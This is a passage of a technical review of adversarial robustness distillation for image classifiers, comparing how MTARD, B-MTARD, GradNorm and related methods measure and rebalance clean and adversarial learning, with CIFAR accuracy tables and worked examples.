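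On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CA-AT at γ = 0.8 reached 86.59% accuracy on clean images and 74.42% under PGD, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for adversarial training with equal weights. But the same network scored only 35.17% under AutoAttack, below the 45.83% that Zi and colleagues measured for a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18, though the training settings differ. Raising γ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.09% and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.72%, which looks like the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

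Such a gap between PGD and AutoAttack usually means that PGD is relying on misleading gradients. Xue and colleagues tested for this with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The CA-AT network scored 73.44%, compared with 68.08% for adversarial training with equal weights. But an ordinarily trained network, which should have almost no robustness, scored 70.30% on the same test. The attack was evidently too weak to show whether the gradients were misleading, and most of the apparent gain in robustness may not be real.

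### How often do the gradients conflict?

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach, again in adversarial training. For each batch, it tried small steps along three gradients: the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient, and a second adversarial gradient computed after a small harmful change to the parameters. It measured how each step changed the margins on attacked images, then combined the gradients in the proportions expected to improve those margins most. The coefficients had to add up to 1 but could be negative.

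The clean gradient soon received a negative coefficient in almost every batch. To test whether this mattered, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient and let the other two adapt. Lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raised a WideResNet's accuracy under PGD from 55.53% to 57.40% but reduced its clean accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%.

Despite this apparent conflict, the combined update nearly always pointed partly along the clean gradient. In the last 50 epochs of a run with the same limit on the coefficients, it pointed against the clean gradient in only 0.92% of batches. Since the clean gradient's coefficient was negative, this shared direction must have come from the adversarial gradients. The gradients of a batch therefore seem to agree more often than they conflict, but the clean gradient can still make up a larger share of the update than is best for robustness. The best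 share also depends on the attack. With all three coefficients free, the method beat its baseline by 2.47 points under PGD but scored 0.36 points lower under AutoAttack.

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) reports very low cosine similarities when adapting pretrained robust networks to new datasets. However, its adversarial loss penalises the difference between the network's own outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Training can reduce that difference by changing either output, which creates a kind of conflict that a fixed teacher largely avoids.

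### Pulling clean representations towards attacked ones

Invariance regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises a network for responding differently to an image and its adversarial version. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) applies it to representations, the values that an inner layer computes from the image. It also studies adversarial training rather than distillation.

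Suppose one of these values is 1 for a clean image and −1 for its attacked version, and positive values indicate the correct class. The network can reduce the distance by raising the attacked value towards 1, which Waseda and colleagues call purification, or by lowering the clean value towards −1, which they call corruption. A symmetric penalty does both, and if the two values meet at 0, the feature no longer indicates the class.

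Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of this penalty with that of the classification losses on clean and attacked images. The cosine similarity between the gradients stayed near zero, and they conflicted on more than 40% of the parameters. The conflict was strong when only the corruption part of the penalty was kept and eased when only the purification part was kept. They isolate the purification part with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a constant so that the penalty moves only the attacked one.

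Removing the conflict did not reliably improve the network. Waseda and colleagues also gave clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation, the layers that rescale inner values using their average and spread over a batch. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found:

| Change to training | Cosine between gradients | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
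| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |

The stop-gradient alone raised the cosine from 0.06 to 0.68 but slightly lowered both accuracies. Separate normalisation raised both accuracies, although the cosine stayed low. Waseda and colleagues explain that clean and attacked images have different averages and spreads, so shared normalisation layers suit neither. The stop-gradient widens that difference because it weakens the pressure towards similar representations, and it helps once clean and attacked images have separate normalisation layers.

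Normalisation can greatly shift the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their full method, and it scored 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% under PGD. When they switched it to the normalisation layers used for clean images and left every other parameter unchanged, it scored 92.84% on clean images and 1.98% under PGD.

The corruption mechanism applies only indirectly to robust distillation. A pretrained teacher's output is a constant, like the clean representation behind a stop-gradient, so the student cannot lower its loss by making the target worse. Waseda and colleagues suggest this partly explains why distillation-based defences do well. But a student uses the same parameters, and usually the same normalisation layers, for clean and attacked images, so learning to match a teacher on one kind of image can still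 disturb its outputs on the other.

### Easy and hard examples in distillation

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, studied distillation itself. Their student trains only on attacked images, and its target is a mixture of the hard label and the teacher's output on the attacked image. Teacher and student are both ResNet-18s. Even without a separate clean loss, the choice of teacher shifted the balance between the skills:

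| Teacher | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22% | 46.99% | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary training | 86.28% | 44.63% | 62.09% | 19.56% |
| Adversarial training | 82.70% | 47.66% | 56.87% | 24.61% |

Competition between two loss terms is therefore not the only source of unequal learning. The teacher's effect looks somewhat larger in the table than it is, because Maroto and colleagues tuned the settings for clean accuracy with the ordinarily trained teacher and for robustness with the adversarially trained one.

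One experiment tested which examples distillation affects, using networks trained on just two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and aeroplanes. Each image's difficulty was its cross-entropy averaged over all training epochs, and the probabilities that the teacher and student gave the correct class were recorded after every epoch. These probabilities developed in much the same way for both networks on easy images but diverged on hard ones, especially when the images were attacked. The student ended up slightly less confident in the correct class than its robust teacher on the easiest attacked images, and more confident on hard ones.

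A student that neglected whatever was hard would show the opposite pattern. But this is a limited test of robust distillation, since it used two classes, no clean loss and a student as large as its teacher. The student also followed a different learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of the difference.

More confidence on hard examples is not always a good sign. Lee and Chung prove, in a simplified model, that distillation produces almost the same gradient as plain adversarial training on examples the student can learn robustly. The teacher makes a difference on examples the student cannot learn robustly, where only a suitable one keeps the student from memorising noise.

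### Are failed examples under-learned?

Many methods give more weight to images on which an attack succeeds, on the assumption that the network has not learned them well enough. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, tested this assumption in adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 image, they measured the mean squared difference between a ResNet-18's logits on the clean and attacked versions, then compared the images on which the network failed with those on which it withstood the attack.

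Wang and Liu tested an ordinarily trained network with random changes to the images, and its logits moved further on the failures than on the successes, as one would expect. A network trained on randomly changed images showed a smaller difference in the same direction. After PGD training, however, the logits moved less on the failures than on the successes. Wang and Liu conclude that the network over-learns the failures during adversarial training, and that these fail because the decision boundary lies too close to them.

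The finding depends on what "learned" means. Suppose an attack reduces one image's margin from 5 to 2 and another's from 1 to −0.5. The second margin fell half as much, so by Wang and Liu's measure the network has learned the second image better. But the network now gets that image wrong, and its logistic loss is 0.97, against 0.13 for the first, so it is under-learned by the measure that training uses. The relative loss, introduced in the next section, is also based on the loss and would not measure this kind of stability.

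The failures also include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which can count as failures even if the attack doesn't change their logits. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Wang and Liu's main results has 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under PGD. If nearly all its clean errors remain errors under attack, they make up about a third of the failures.

The second image in the example had a clean margin of only 1, so raising its clean and attacked margins together would let the model classify it correctly under attack, even if its logits became no more stable. On such images, the clean and adversarial losses can work together, especially in a method like RSLAD that gives both the same target. Giving the adversarial loss extra weight may then help less than its high value suggests.

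Wang and Liu's remedy is a penalty that makes the logits change evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. Adding it to PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. Results with three other training methods were mostly positive, though with one, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 points. These gains only weakly support the claim of over-learning, because a network whose logits never changed along the path would incur no penalty.

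## How can unequal learning be measured during training?

Training already computes the clean and adversarial losses at every step, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation. But the two losses can be on different scales, so a higher loss on one type of example does not always mean that the student has learned that type less well.

### Relative loss

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, a method for balancing several tasks in one network, showed the problem with two artificial tasks. The tasks were about equally complex, but the target values of one were 100 times as large, which makes its squared errors about 10,000 times as large. When both losses had equal weight, the large-scale task dominated training and kept the network from learning the other. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each loss with its own starting value:

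relative loss at step t = loss at step t / loss at step 0

The relative loss starts at 1 and would reach 0 if the student matched its teacher exactly. Zhao and colleagues, who use it in B-MTARD, interpret it as the share of a teacher's knowledge that the student has not yet learned.

In the artificial example, the division removes the difference in scale completely, because the factor of 10,000 is in both the current and starting losses. In robust distillation, the starting losses depend on how confident the teachers are, so the correction is less exact.

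### Knowledge scale

An untrained network has no reason to prefer any class, so Zhao and colleagues assume that it gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. They define a teacher's knowledge scale K as the KL divergence between the teacher's output p and this uniform prediction:

K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1/C))

= Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + ln C × Σ pᵢ

= ln C − H(p)

The last line follows because the probabilities add up to 1. K is 0 for a teacher that gives every class the same probability, and ln C for one that gives a single class probability 1.

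The earlier values of 2.25 and 1.34 for B-MTARD's clean and robust teachers are their average knowledge scales before any adjustment (2.2518 and 1.3379 to four decimals). CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so ln C is 2.3026. Subtracting the knowledge scales from ln C gives average entropies of about 0.05 and 0.96 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. An even choice among n classes has an entropy of ln n, so the clean teacher's average entropy is equivalent to an even choice among about 1.05 classes, and the robust teacher's to one among about 2.6.

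The word "knowledge" overstates what this quantity measures. A hard label has the largest possible knowledge scale, although the usual argument for distillation is that soft labels hold more information. The clean teacher reaches 98% of that maximum, so its outputs in training are close to hard labels. The scale also does not depend on whether the teacher is right. Swapping a teacher's probabilities for cat and truck on every image would leave its knowledge scale unchanged.

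The scale takes almost no extra computation, since the teacher's outputs are needed for the loss anyway. However, its average over all images is probably too coarse to predict the student's test accuracy. Lee and Chung found that a teacher's entropy on the training images the student can't learn robustly is a strong indicator of how robust the student becomes. For a ResNet-18, these are only about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, so a teacher with one more nat of entropy on each of them would have an average knowledge scale only 0.10 lower.

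### How the teacher's confidence affects relative loss

A student that starts with uniform predictions has a starting loss equal to the teacher's knowledge scale, here about 2.25 for the clean loss and 1.34 for the adversarial one. (This follows from the definitions and is not a measurement by Zhao and colleagues.) For a student with current output q, the relative loss is then approximately

KL(p ‖ q) / (ln C − H(p))

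The teacher's output p is in both the numerator and the denominator, so the relative loss depends on the teacher's confidence as well as on how hard the examples are.

Suppose that the clean loss has fallen to 0.60 and the adversarial loss to 0.50. The choice of measure decides which skill seems to be behind:

| Measure | Clean | Adversarial | Seems further behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.60 | 0.50 | Clean |
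| KL divergence / knowledge scale | 0.27 | 0.37 | Adversarial |
| KL divergence / ln 10 | 0.26 | 0.22 | Clean |
| Cross-entropy / ln 10 | 0.28 | 0.64 | Adversarial |

The second row is the relative loss. The last two rows use ln C, which Chen and colleagues recommend as a theoretical starting value for cross-entropy when the measured one depends heavily on the random initial weights. This value works for hard labels but not for soft ones. Dividing both KL divergences by ln 10 does not change their order. Cross-entropy includes the teacher's own entropy, so a student that matched the robust teacher perfectly would still appear to have 42% left to learn. For soft labels, the right theoretical starting value is the knowledge scale.

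Methods like RSLAD use the teacher's output on the clean image as the target for both clean and adversarial images, so the two losses have the same theoretical starting value. The relative losses are therefore in the same order as the raw losses and give little new information.

Even with the right starting value, relative loss still depends on the teacher's confidence. A student might give the correct one of ten classes a probability of 0.6 and spread the rest evenly. Its relative loss is 0.21 against a teacher that gives the correct class 0.99 and also spreads the rest evenly, but 0.07 against one that gives it 0.8. The student's prediction is equally good in both cases, but it is closer to the second teacher's. Relative loss measures the student's progress towards matching a particular teacher rather than its skill at classifying images.

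### Weaknesses of relative loss

B-MTARD takes its starting losses from the first training step, which uses a single batch of 128 images. The attack can already have some effect then. If it lowers an untrained student's probability for the correct class from 0.1 to 0.08, the starting adversarial loss rises by about 0.17, to 1.51. The relative adversarial loss in the example above would then be 0.33 instead of 0.37, so the adversarial skill would still seem to be behind, but by less.

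Starting values can also go out of date. B-MTARD changes the teachers' temperatures during training, as the next section explains, and by the last epoch the clean teacher's knowledge scale has fallen to 1.25, while the stored starting loss remains about 2.25. A student that had learned nothing and still gave uniform predictions would therefore have a relative clean loss of 0.55, as if it had learned almost half of the clean teacher's knowledge. This error makes clean learning seem further ahead than it is.

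Relative loss also doesn't show whether the clean and adversarial gradients conflict. Chen and colleagues' full method measures the length of each task's gradient as well, usually only at the last layer the tasks share. This added about 5% to training time in one of their experiments. B-MTARD uses only the losses. Gradient lengths would show which loss has more influence on the student, but not whether the gradients conflict.

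There is little evidence that relative loss predicts test accuracy. Zhao and colleagues plotted both relative losses for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The gap between them was smaller when MTARD adjusted the loss weights than when both weights stayed at 0.5, and weighted robust accuracy under PGD was 0.87 points higher. This is a single comparison, and something other than the smaller gap may have caused the improvement.

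The student's test results can also be compared with those of its teachers. The MTARD student reaches 93.8% of the clean teacher's accuracy on clean images and 91.7% of the robust teacher's accuracy under PGD, which looks fairly balanced. Under AutoAttack, however, it reaches only 87.0% of the robust teacher's accuracy. The relative adversarial loss comes from a ten-step PGD attack on training images, so it may not reveal a weakness to stronger attacks.

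### Scoring individual examples

An average loss can fall because the student improves a little on every image or because it improves a lot on a few. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give each training image its own difficulty score. They first average the image's loss over all training epochs, attacking it anew in each epoch. Writing L̄(x) for this average, the score is

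d(x) = P[L̄(x) > L̄(z)] + ½ P[L̄(x) = L̄(z)]

where z is an image picked at random from the same set. The score is the share of images that are easier than x, with ties counted as half. If five images have average losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0, the fourth is harder than three of the five and ties with itself, so it scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The hardest images score close to 1 and the easiest close to 0. The 2021 version by Liu, Huang and colleagues, which has the same title, uses the opposite scale, and the example images in the 2024 version still show the old values.

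Liu and colleagues claim that the score depends mainly on the image and the attack, and hardly at all on the network's architecture or the length of training. They tested this by computing each image's score in two settings and averaging the absolute differences across images. Unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 on average (the paper gives 0.375). The average difference was only 0.03 between a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet, compared with 0.17 between clean training and PGD training.

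These numbers may not support the claim for attacked images. In the comparison of attacks, two PGD runs with the same architecture differed by 0.086, almost three times the difference between the two architectures. In the comparison of architectures, repeated runs of a ResNet-18 differed by 0.0189, the same value reported for clean training in the comparison of attacks. The architectures may therefore have been compared only on clean images, although the text describes a PGD attack.

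Networks can differ in how many images they learn even if they rank the images by difficulty in the same order. In Lee and Chung's experiments, MobileNetV2 consistently failed on 8,979 CIFAR-10 training images under attack, far more than the larger networks did. The difficulty score reflects only the order, and its average is always 0.5 however well the student is doing, so it can't show whether adversarial learning as a whole is behind. Comparing scores computed on clean and attacked images can show which images the attack makes disproportionately hard.

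The complete score requires a full training run. Liu and colleagues needed about six hours to train a ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 epochs on a machine with four graphics processors, and a day to train the WideResNet. During training, a running average of each image's loss could estimate the score and would require storing only one number per image. The score also can't distinguish a difficult image from a mislabelled one. Some of the hardest images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are ambiguous or mislabelled, and a student gains little from learning them.

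The score helps explain changes in test accuracy. Like Lee and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training on only the hardest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images gives robust test accuracy close to chance, even after 600 epochs. With 10,000 random images, robust accuracy declined late in training, but with the easiest 10,000 it did not. Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset and divided the images into ten groups by difficulty. The loss fell first on the easiest group. Later, it fell fastest on the hard groups, while robust test error rose.

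This is a serious problem for using relative loss as a guide to test accuracy. If a student memorises hard images late in training, its adversarial loss falls, which would count as progress even as its robustness on new images gets worse. The problem may be smaller in distillation, where robust overfitting is often milder than with the hard labels Liu and colleagues used.

### Scoring classes

In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness*, Yue, Mou and colleagues found that students learn robustness very unevenly across classes. Under AutoAttack, an MTARD student kept 96.11% of its robust teacher's accuracy on cars but only 63.52% on cats. An RSLAD student kept 94.56% on cars and 89.70% on cats. A single adversarial loss for all classes does not show these differences.

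Their method, Fair-ARD, estimates how close the images of each class are to the student's decision boundary. The exact distance is hard to compute for a deep network, so Yue and colleagues count how many PGD steps it takes before the student misclassifies an image:

class score = average, over the images in the class, of the smallest number of steps that changes the answer to a wrong one

An image that the student gets wrong without an attack counts as 0, and one that it gets right throughout the attack counts as the maximum, for example 10. A low value means a hard class, unlike in Liu and colleagues' score.

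The count gives more detail than a pass/fail score. Suppose one class has four images with counts of 1, 1, 1 and 10, and another has four with counts of 9, 9, 9 and 10. If only the last image in each class survives the attack, both classes have 25% robust accuracy, but their class scores are 3.25 and 9.25.

The count is only a rough guide to distance, however. With the usual step of 2/255 and bound of 8/255, a colour value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after about four steps. Later steps mostly search among images already near the limit, so an image with a count of 9 is not necessarily three times as far from the boundary as one with a count of 3. A low class score also does not show whether the model misclassifies the clean images or is fooled after only a few attack steps.

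Yue and colleagues update the scores once per epoch, using the whole training set and the model from the previous epoch. Running a separate attack on every image would roughly double the time spent on attacks. Recording the counts during the attacks already used for training would take much less time, although the student would change slightly between the first batch and the last.

The score's link to test accuracy comes from experiments in which harder classes or images received more weight in the loss. For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was:

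| Method | Basis for the weights | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | None | 49.05% | 16.90% |
| FRL-ARD | Pass/fail, by class | 47.84% | 23.90% |
| Fair-ARD | Step count, by class | 49.13% | 29.20% |
| GAIR-ARD | Step count, by image | 40.88% | 18.90% |

Fair-ARD did much better on the worst class than the method with a pass/fail score. But the two methods also turn scores into weights differently, so the finer score may not explain the whole difference. GAIR-ARD applies the same step-count measure to individual images and lost more than eight points overall. Yue and colleagues found that its weights differed between images by several orders of magnitude, which may have made the network's gradients misleading.

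Weighting by class can also shift the balance between clean and adversarial learning. When Yue and colleagues applied their class weights to MTARD, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.10% to 50.60%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 81.98%. They suggest that the class weights increased the influence of the robust teacher and reduced that of the clean one.

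## How can the training be rebalanced as it runs?

A fixed weight α has to suit the whole training run, even though the clean and adversarial losses fall at different speeds. B-MTARD replaces it with two controls that act during training. Normalization Loss Balance shifts weight to whichever loss has the larger relative value. Entropy-Based Balance changes the teachers' temperatures until their outputs have about the same entropy.

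### Shifting weight to the loss that is behind

The first control dates from MTARD, where Zhao and colleagues called it Adaptive Normalization Loss. Write R_c and R_a for the relative clean and adversarial losses. At every training step, the method computes a target for the clean weight w,

target = R_c^β / (R_c^β + R_a^β)

and moves w a small part of the way towards it:

new w = r × target + (1 − r) × old w

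The adversarial loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The exponent β controls how strongly the target changes in response to an imbalance, and the rate r controls how quickly the weight moves toward that target. Zhao and colleagues use β = 1 and r = 0.025. The same formula works for more than two teachers if the denominator includes every relative loss.

In the previous section's example, the relative losses were 0.267 (clean) and 0.373 (adversarial), so the adversarial skill was behind. With β = 1, the target for the clean weight is 0.267 / (0.267 + 0.373) = 0.417. With β = 4, it is about 0.21, because raising both losses to the fourth power increases their ratio.

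A single step moves the weight only from 0.5 to 0.498. The remaining distance to the target shrinks by 2.5% per step, so it halves in about 27 steps. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps at MTARD's batch size of 128, and training lasts 300 epochs, so the weight can easily keep up with the losses. The gradual update also smooths out differences between batches. If the noise in the target were independent between batches, the noise in the weight would be about a ninth as large.

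MTARD repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Attack the student with ten steps of PGD to make an adversarial example from each clean image.
2. Compute the clean loss against the clean teacher and the adversarial loss against the robust teacher.
3. In the first batch only, store both losses as starting values.
4. Divide each loss by its starting value and update the two weights.
5. Update the student using the weighted sum of the losses.

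B-MTARD adds the temperature adjustment to this loop. Neither control needs an extra attack or an extra pass through a network.

Zhao and colleagues designed the weights to stop either teacher from dominating the student. If the clean teacher has too much influence for a while, the relative clean loss drops and weight moves to the robust teacher. If the relative clean loss later rises above the relative adversarial loss, weight moves back to the clean teacher.

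A simpler alternative would be to average the two teachers' outputs. If both teachers labelled the same image, this would be equivalent to weighting their losses, because

w KL(p₁ ‖ q) + (1 − w) KL(p₂ ‖ q) = KL(w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂ ‖ q) + a constant

where the constant does not depend on the student's output q. In MTARD, however, each teacher labels a different version of the image. A student with enough capacity could therefore match both teachers, whereas averaging would force a compromise on every image.

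### Why some imbalance remains

Suppose the relative losses settle at steady values. The weight then settles at its target, and with β = 1,

w / (1 − w) = R_c / R_a

Equal relative losses therefore always lead to equal weights. But if the adversarial skill would lag under equal weights, the student needs a higher adversarial weight to catch up, and the formula provides one only while the relative adversarial loss is larger. Training settles with a smaller imbalance than before, but some remains. Engineers call this remaining imbalance the steady-state error of proportional control.

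A student with a single adjustable number s shows the size of the effect. Let its relative clean loss be 0.8 × (1 − s)² and its relative adversarial loss 0.1 × s², and let both starting losses be 1. The clean loss is lowest at s = 1 and the adversarial loss at s = 0, so the two compete. After training, the results are:

| Weighting | Clean weight | Relative clean loss | Relative adversarial loss |
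|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.079 |
| Adjusted, β = 1 | 0.333 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Adjusted, β = 4 | 0.284 | 0.046 | 0.058 |
| Weights chosen for exact equality | 0.261 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

With β = 1, the ratio between the losses falls from 8 to 2. A larger β brings the ratio closer to 1, but no finite β makes the losses equal. In this example, making them equal would also raise their sum by more than a fifth compared with equal weights.

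A large exponent β amplifies noise as well as real imbalance. When the relative losses are close, a 1% change in their ratio changes the ratio of the target weights by about β percent. Zhao and colleagues tested several exponents for B-MTARD and kept β = 1 for their main experiments.

MTARD's test results also show that the same weighting formula can lead to very different balances. The table gives each student's clean accuracy as a share of the clean teacher's, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD as a share of the robust teacher's. The shares are calculated from the accuracies Zhao and colleagues report.

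| Student and dataset | Share of clean teacher's accuracy | Share of robust teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 74.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the two students had the same teachers, exponent and rate, but MobileNetV2 ended up far less balanced. Its lower capacity probably made robustness harder to learn. The weights respond to training losses, so they can't correct a gap that appears only on test images. Choosing the checkpoint by weighted robust accuracy may also have favoured clean accuracy.

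### How GradNorm differs

MTARD's formula is a simplified version of GradNorm, the multi-task method that introduced relative loss. GradNorm also gives more influence to tasks with larger relative losses, but it measures influence by the length of each task's weighted gradient. Chen and colleagues set a target for that length:

target length for task i = average length × (Rᵢ / average R)^exponent

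Chen and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the actual and target gradient lengths, and adjust the task weights by gradient descent on this sum. They treat the targets as constants, because otherwise the weights could drift towards zero. After each update, they rescale the weights to add up to the number of tasks, so that the balancing doesn't change the overall learning rate.

With an exponent of 1, GradNorm settles where

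w |g_c| / ((1 − w) |g_a|) = R_c / R_a

The formula for MTARD is the same without the gradient lengths, so the two methods choose the same weights only if the clean and adversarial gradients are equally long. The earlier two-parameter example, with gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), shows how much this can matter. If the relative losses are again 0.267 and 0.373, the methods give these first-order changes, in units of the learning rate:

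| Method | Clean weight | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | falls by 3.0 | rises by 0.50 |
| MTARD, β = 1 | 0.42 | falls by 2.0 | rises by 0.08 |
| MTARD, β = 4 | 0.21 | rises by 0.5 | falls by 0.97 |
| GradNorm, exponent 1 | 0.25 | falls by 0.02 | falls by 0.74 |

With β = 1, MTARD's weights improve on equal weights, but the adversarial loss still rises. In actual training, that rise would increase R_a, and MTARD would then shift more weight to the adversarial loss. With β = 4, MTARD's weights overcorrect. GradNorm accounts for the clean gradient's greater length and finds a weight that lowers both losses, although it barely lowers the clean one. It does not measure the angle between the gradients, so it could also fail if they conflicted more strongly.

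The missing gradient lengths cause a more general problem. MTARD compares tasks by relative loss, which removes differences in scale, but it applies the resulting weights to the original losses, which still differ in scale. In Chen and colleagues' artificial example, one task's squared errors were about 10,000 times as large as the other's. Both relative losses start at 1, so MTARD's formula would give the tasks equal weight, and the task with the larger errors would dominate. Even if that task's relative loss fell to 0.01 while the other's stayed at 1, its weight would be only 100 times smaller than the other's, too little to offset a factor of 10,000.

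The difference in robust distillation is much smaller. An untrained student's clean loss is about 1.7 times its adversarial loss with the knowledge scales of B-MTARD's two teachers. But MTARD's weights alone cannot remove even this difference, so there is still a reason to adjust the teachers as well.

### What GradNorm's experiments suggest about adjustable weights

Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on indoor photographs, training one network to estimate depth, identify objects and work out the directions of surfaces. They also trained a network with fixed weights, set to the averages from a completed GradNorm run. The fixed weights did nearly as well overall, and slightly better on two of the three tasks:

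| Weights | Depth error (metres) | Object error | Surface direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| Fixed at GradNorm's averages | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

On this dataset, most of GradNorm's benefit therefore came from finding a good average weight, and continuing to change it added little. In a larger version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with random fixed weights, for part of the usual training time. None beat GradNorm at the same point in training, and networks generally did worse the further their weights were from GradNorm's averages.

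The same comparison would be useful for MTARD. Its ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compares adjustable weights only with weights fixed at 0.5. Another fixed weight might do just as well. If so, the formula would still be useful for finding that weight without a search, but the benefit would not come from responding to changes during training.

GradNorm also shows that balancing can help test accuracy without lowering the training loss. In the larger experiment, it reduced the weight on depth to below 0.10. The depth loss on training images ended much higher than with equal weights, but the depth error on test images fell by about 5%. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower weight as regularisation that kept the network from overfitting a task it learned quickly. Robust distillation may not benefit in the same way, because the adversarial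 loss is more prone to overfitting than the clean loss and receives extra weight when it falls behind.

Chen and colleagues found that almost any exponent between 0 and 3 worked better than equal weights, and that values near 1.5 worked best. Training became unstable above 2 in one of their two networks, and at 3 or more, some weights came too close to zero. For artificial tasks of similar difficulty, they used an exponent of only 0.12. The best exponent evidently depends on how different the tasks are, so MTARD's value of 1 may not suit every pair of teachers.

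Which task receives the extra weight also matters. Chen and colleagues compared GradNorm with uncertainty weighting, which makes each weight roughly the inverse of the task's loss and so favours tasks whose losses are already small. The networks had to locate facial features in face photographs and classify attributes such as gender. With the larger images, the gender error was 18.6% with equal weights, 38.1% with uncertainty weighting, which had shifted weight towards locating features, and 14.4% with GradNorm, which had shifted it towards classification.

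But extra weight is wasted on a task the network can't learn. In the same experiment, the classifiers for glasses and head pose ended up giving the most common answer whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues warn that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks, and suggest detecting and excluding them.

The adversarial loss in robust distillation may be partly stuck for a similar reason. If a small student can't learn to classify some training images under attack, their losses keep the average high. MTARD's weights settle in proportion to the relative losses, so they don't grow without limit. But an adversarial loss that stays high gets a large weight whether more weight would lower it or the student has already reached its limit.

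### Matching the teachers' entropies

Entropy-Based Balance deals with the difference in scale by changing the teachers' outputs. A teacher's knowledge scale is ln C minus its entropy, so two teachers have equal knowledge scales exactly when they have equal entropies. Temperature provides a way to adjust the entropy, because

change in entropy per unit of temperature = Var(z) / τ³

where Var(z) is the variance of the teacher's logits, with each class weighted by its probability at the current temperature. A variance is never negative, so raising the temperature never lowers the entropy. Zhao and colleagues can therefore choose the direction of each adjustment by comparing the two entropies:

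- If the clean teacher has lower entropy, raise its temperature and lower the robust teacher's.
- If the robust teacher has lower entropy, do the opposite.
- Keep both temperatures between 1 and 10.

Zhao and colleagues use a rate of 0.001 for these adjustments.

The two teachers in the earlier example give the correct one of ten classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, and their entropies are 0.08 and 0.94. If the first is the clean teacher and the second the robust one, raising the clean teacher's temperature to about 1.9 lowers its probability for the correct class to 0.8 and makes the two outputs identical. The length of the clean gradient at an untrained student's logits then falls from 0.94 to 0.74, matching the robust teacher's gradient. A temperature that rises by 0.001 per step reaches 1.9 after 900 steps, a little over two epochs on CIFAR-10. This is slower than adjusting the loss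 weights but still quick compared with the whole run.

Real teachers are more confident about some images than others, so matching their average entropies still leaves their entropies different on individual images. It also does not change the class to which a teacher assigns the highest probability. If the clean teacher's answer is wrong, raising its temperature only makes it less confident in that answer.

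On CIFAR-10, the average knowledge scales in the last epoch were:

| | Clean teacher | Robust teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without temperature balancing | 2.2518 | 1.3379 | 0.9139 |
| With temperature balancing | 1.2480 | 1.3249 | −0.0769 |

The adjustment shrank the gap between the two teachers by about 92% and reversed it, leaving the clean teacher slightly less confident than the robust one. Nearly all the change was in the clean teacher, probably because the robust teacher initially had the higher entropy. Its adjustment would have been to a lower temperature, but temperatures could not go below 1.

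Many pairs of temperatures can make the two teachers' entropies equal, some with confident outputs and some with nearly flat ones, so equal entropies do not determine how soft the outputs should be. If the two temperatures always moved by equal amounts in opposite directions, their average would stay at its starting value until one of them reached a limit. The starting temperature therefore matters, and a high one could make both teachers' outputs too flat to teach the student much about the classes.

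### When the two controls work against each other

Balancing the temperatures makes the two losses more comparable, but it also affects the relative losses that determine the weights, because the stored starting losses go out of date. A student that had learned nothing would end training with a relative clean loss of about 0.55. Its relative adversarial loss would still be about 0.99, because the robust teacher's knowledge scale hardly changes.

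With β = 1, the target for the clean weight would then be 0.36, although neither skill was ahead of the other. B-MTARD would shift weight to the robust teacher only because the clean teacher had become less confident.

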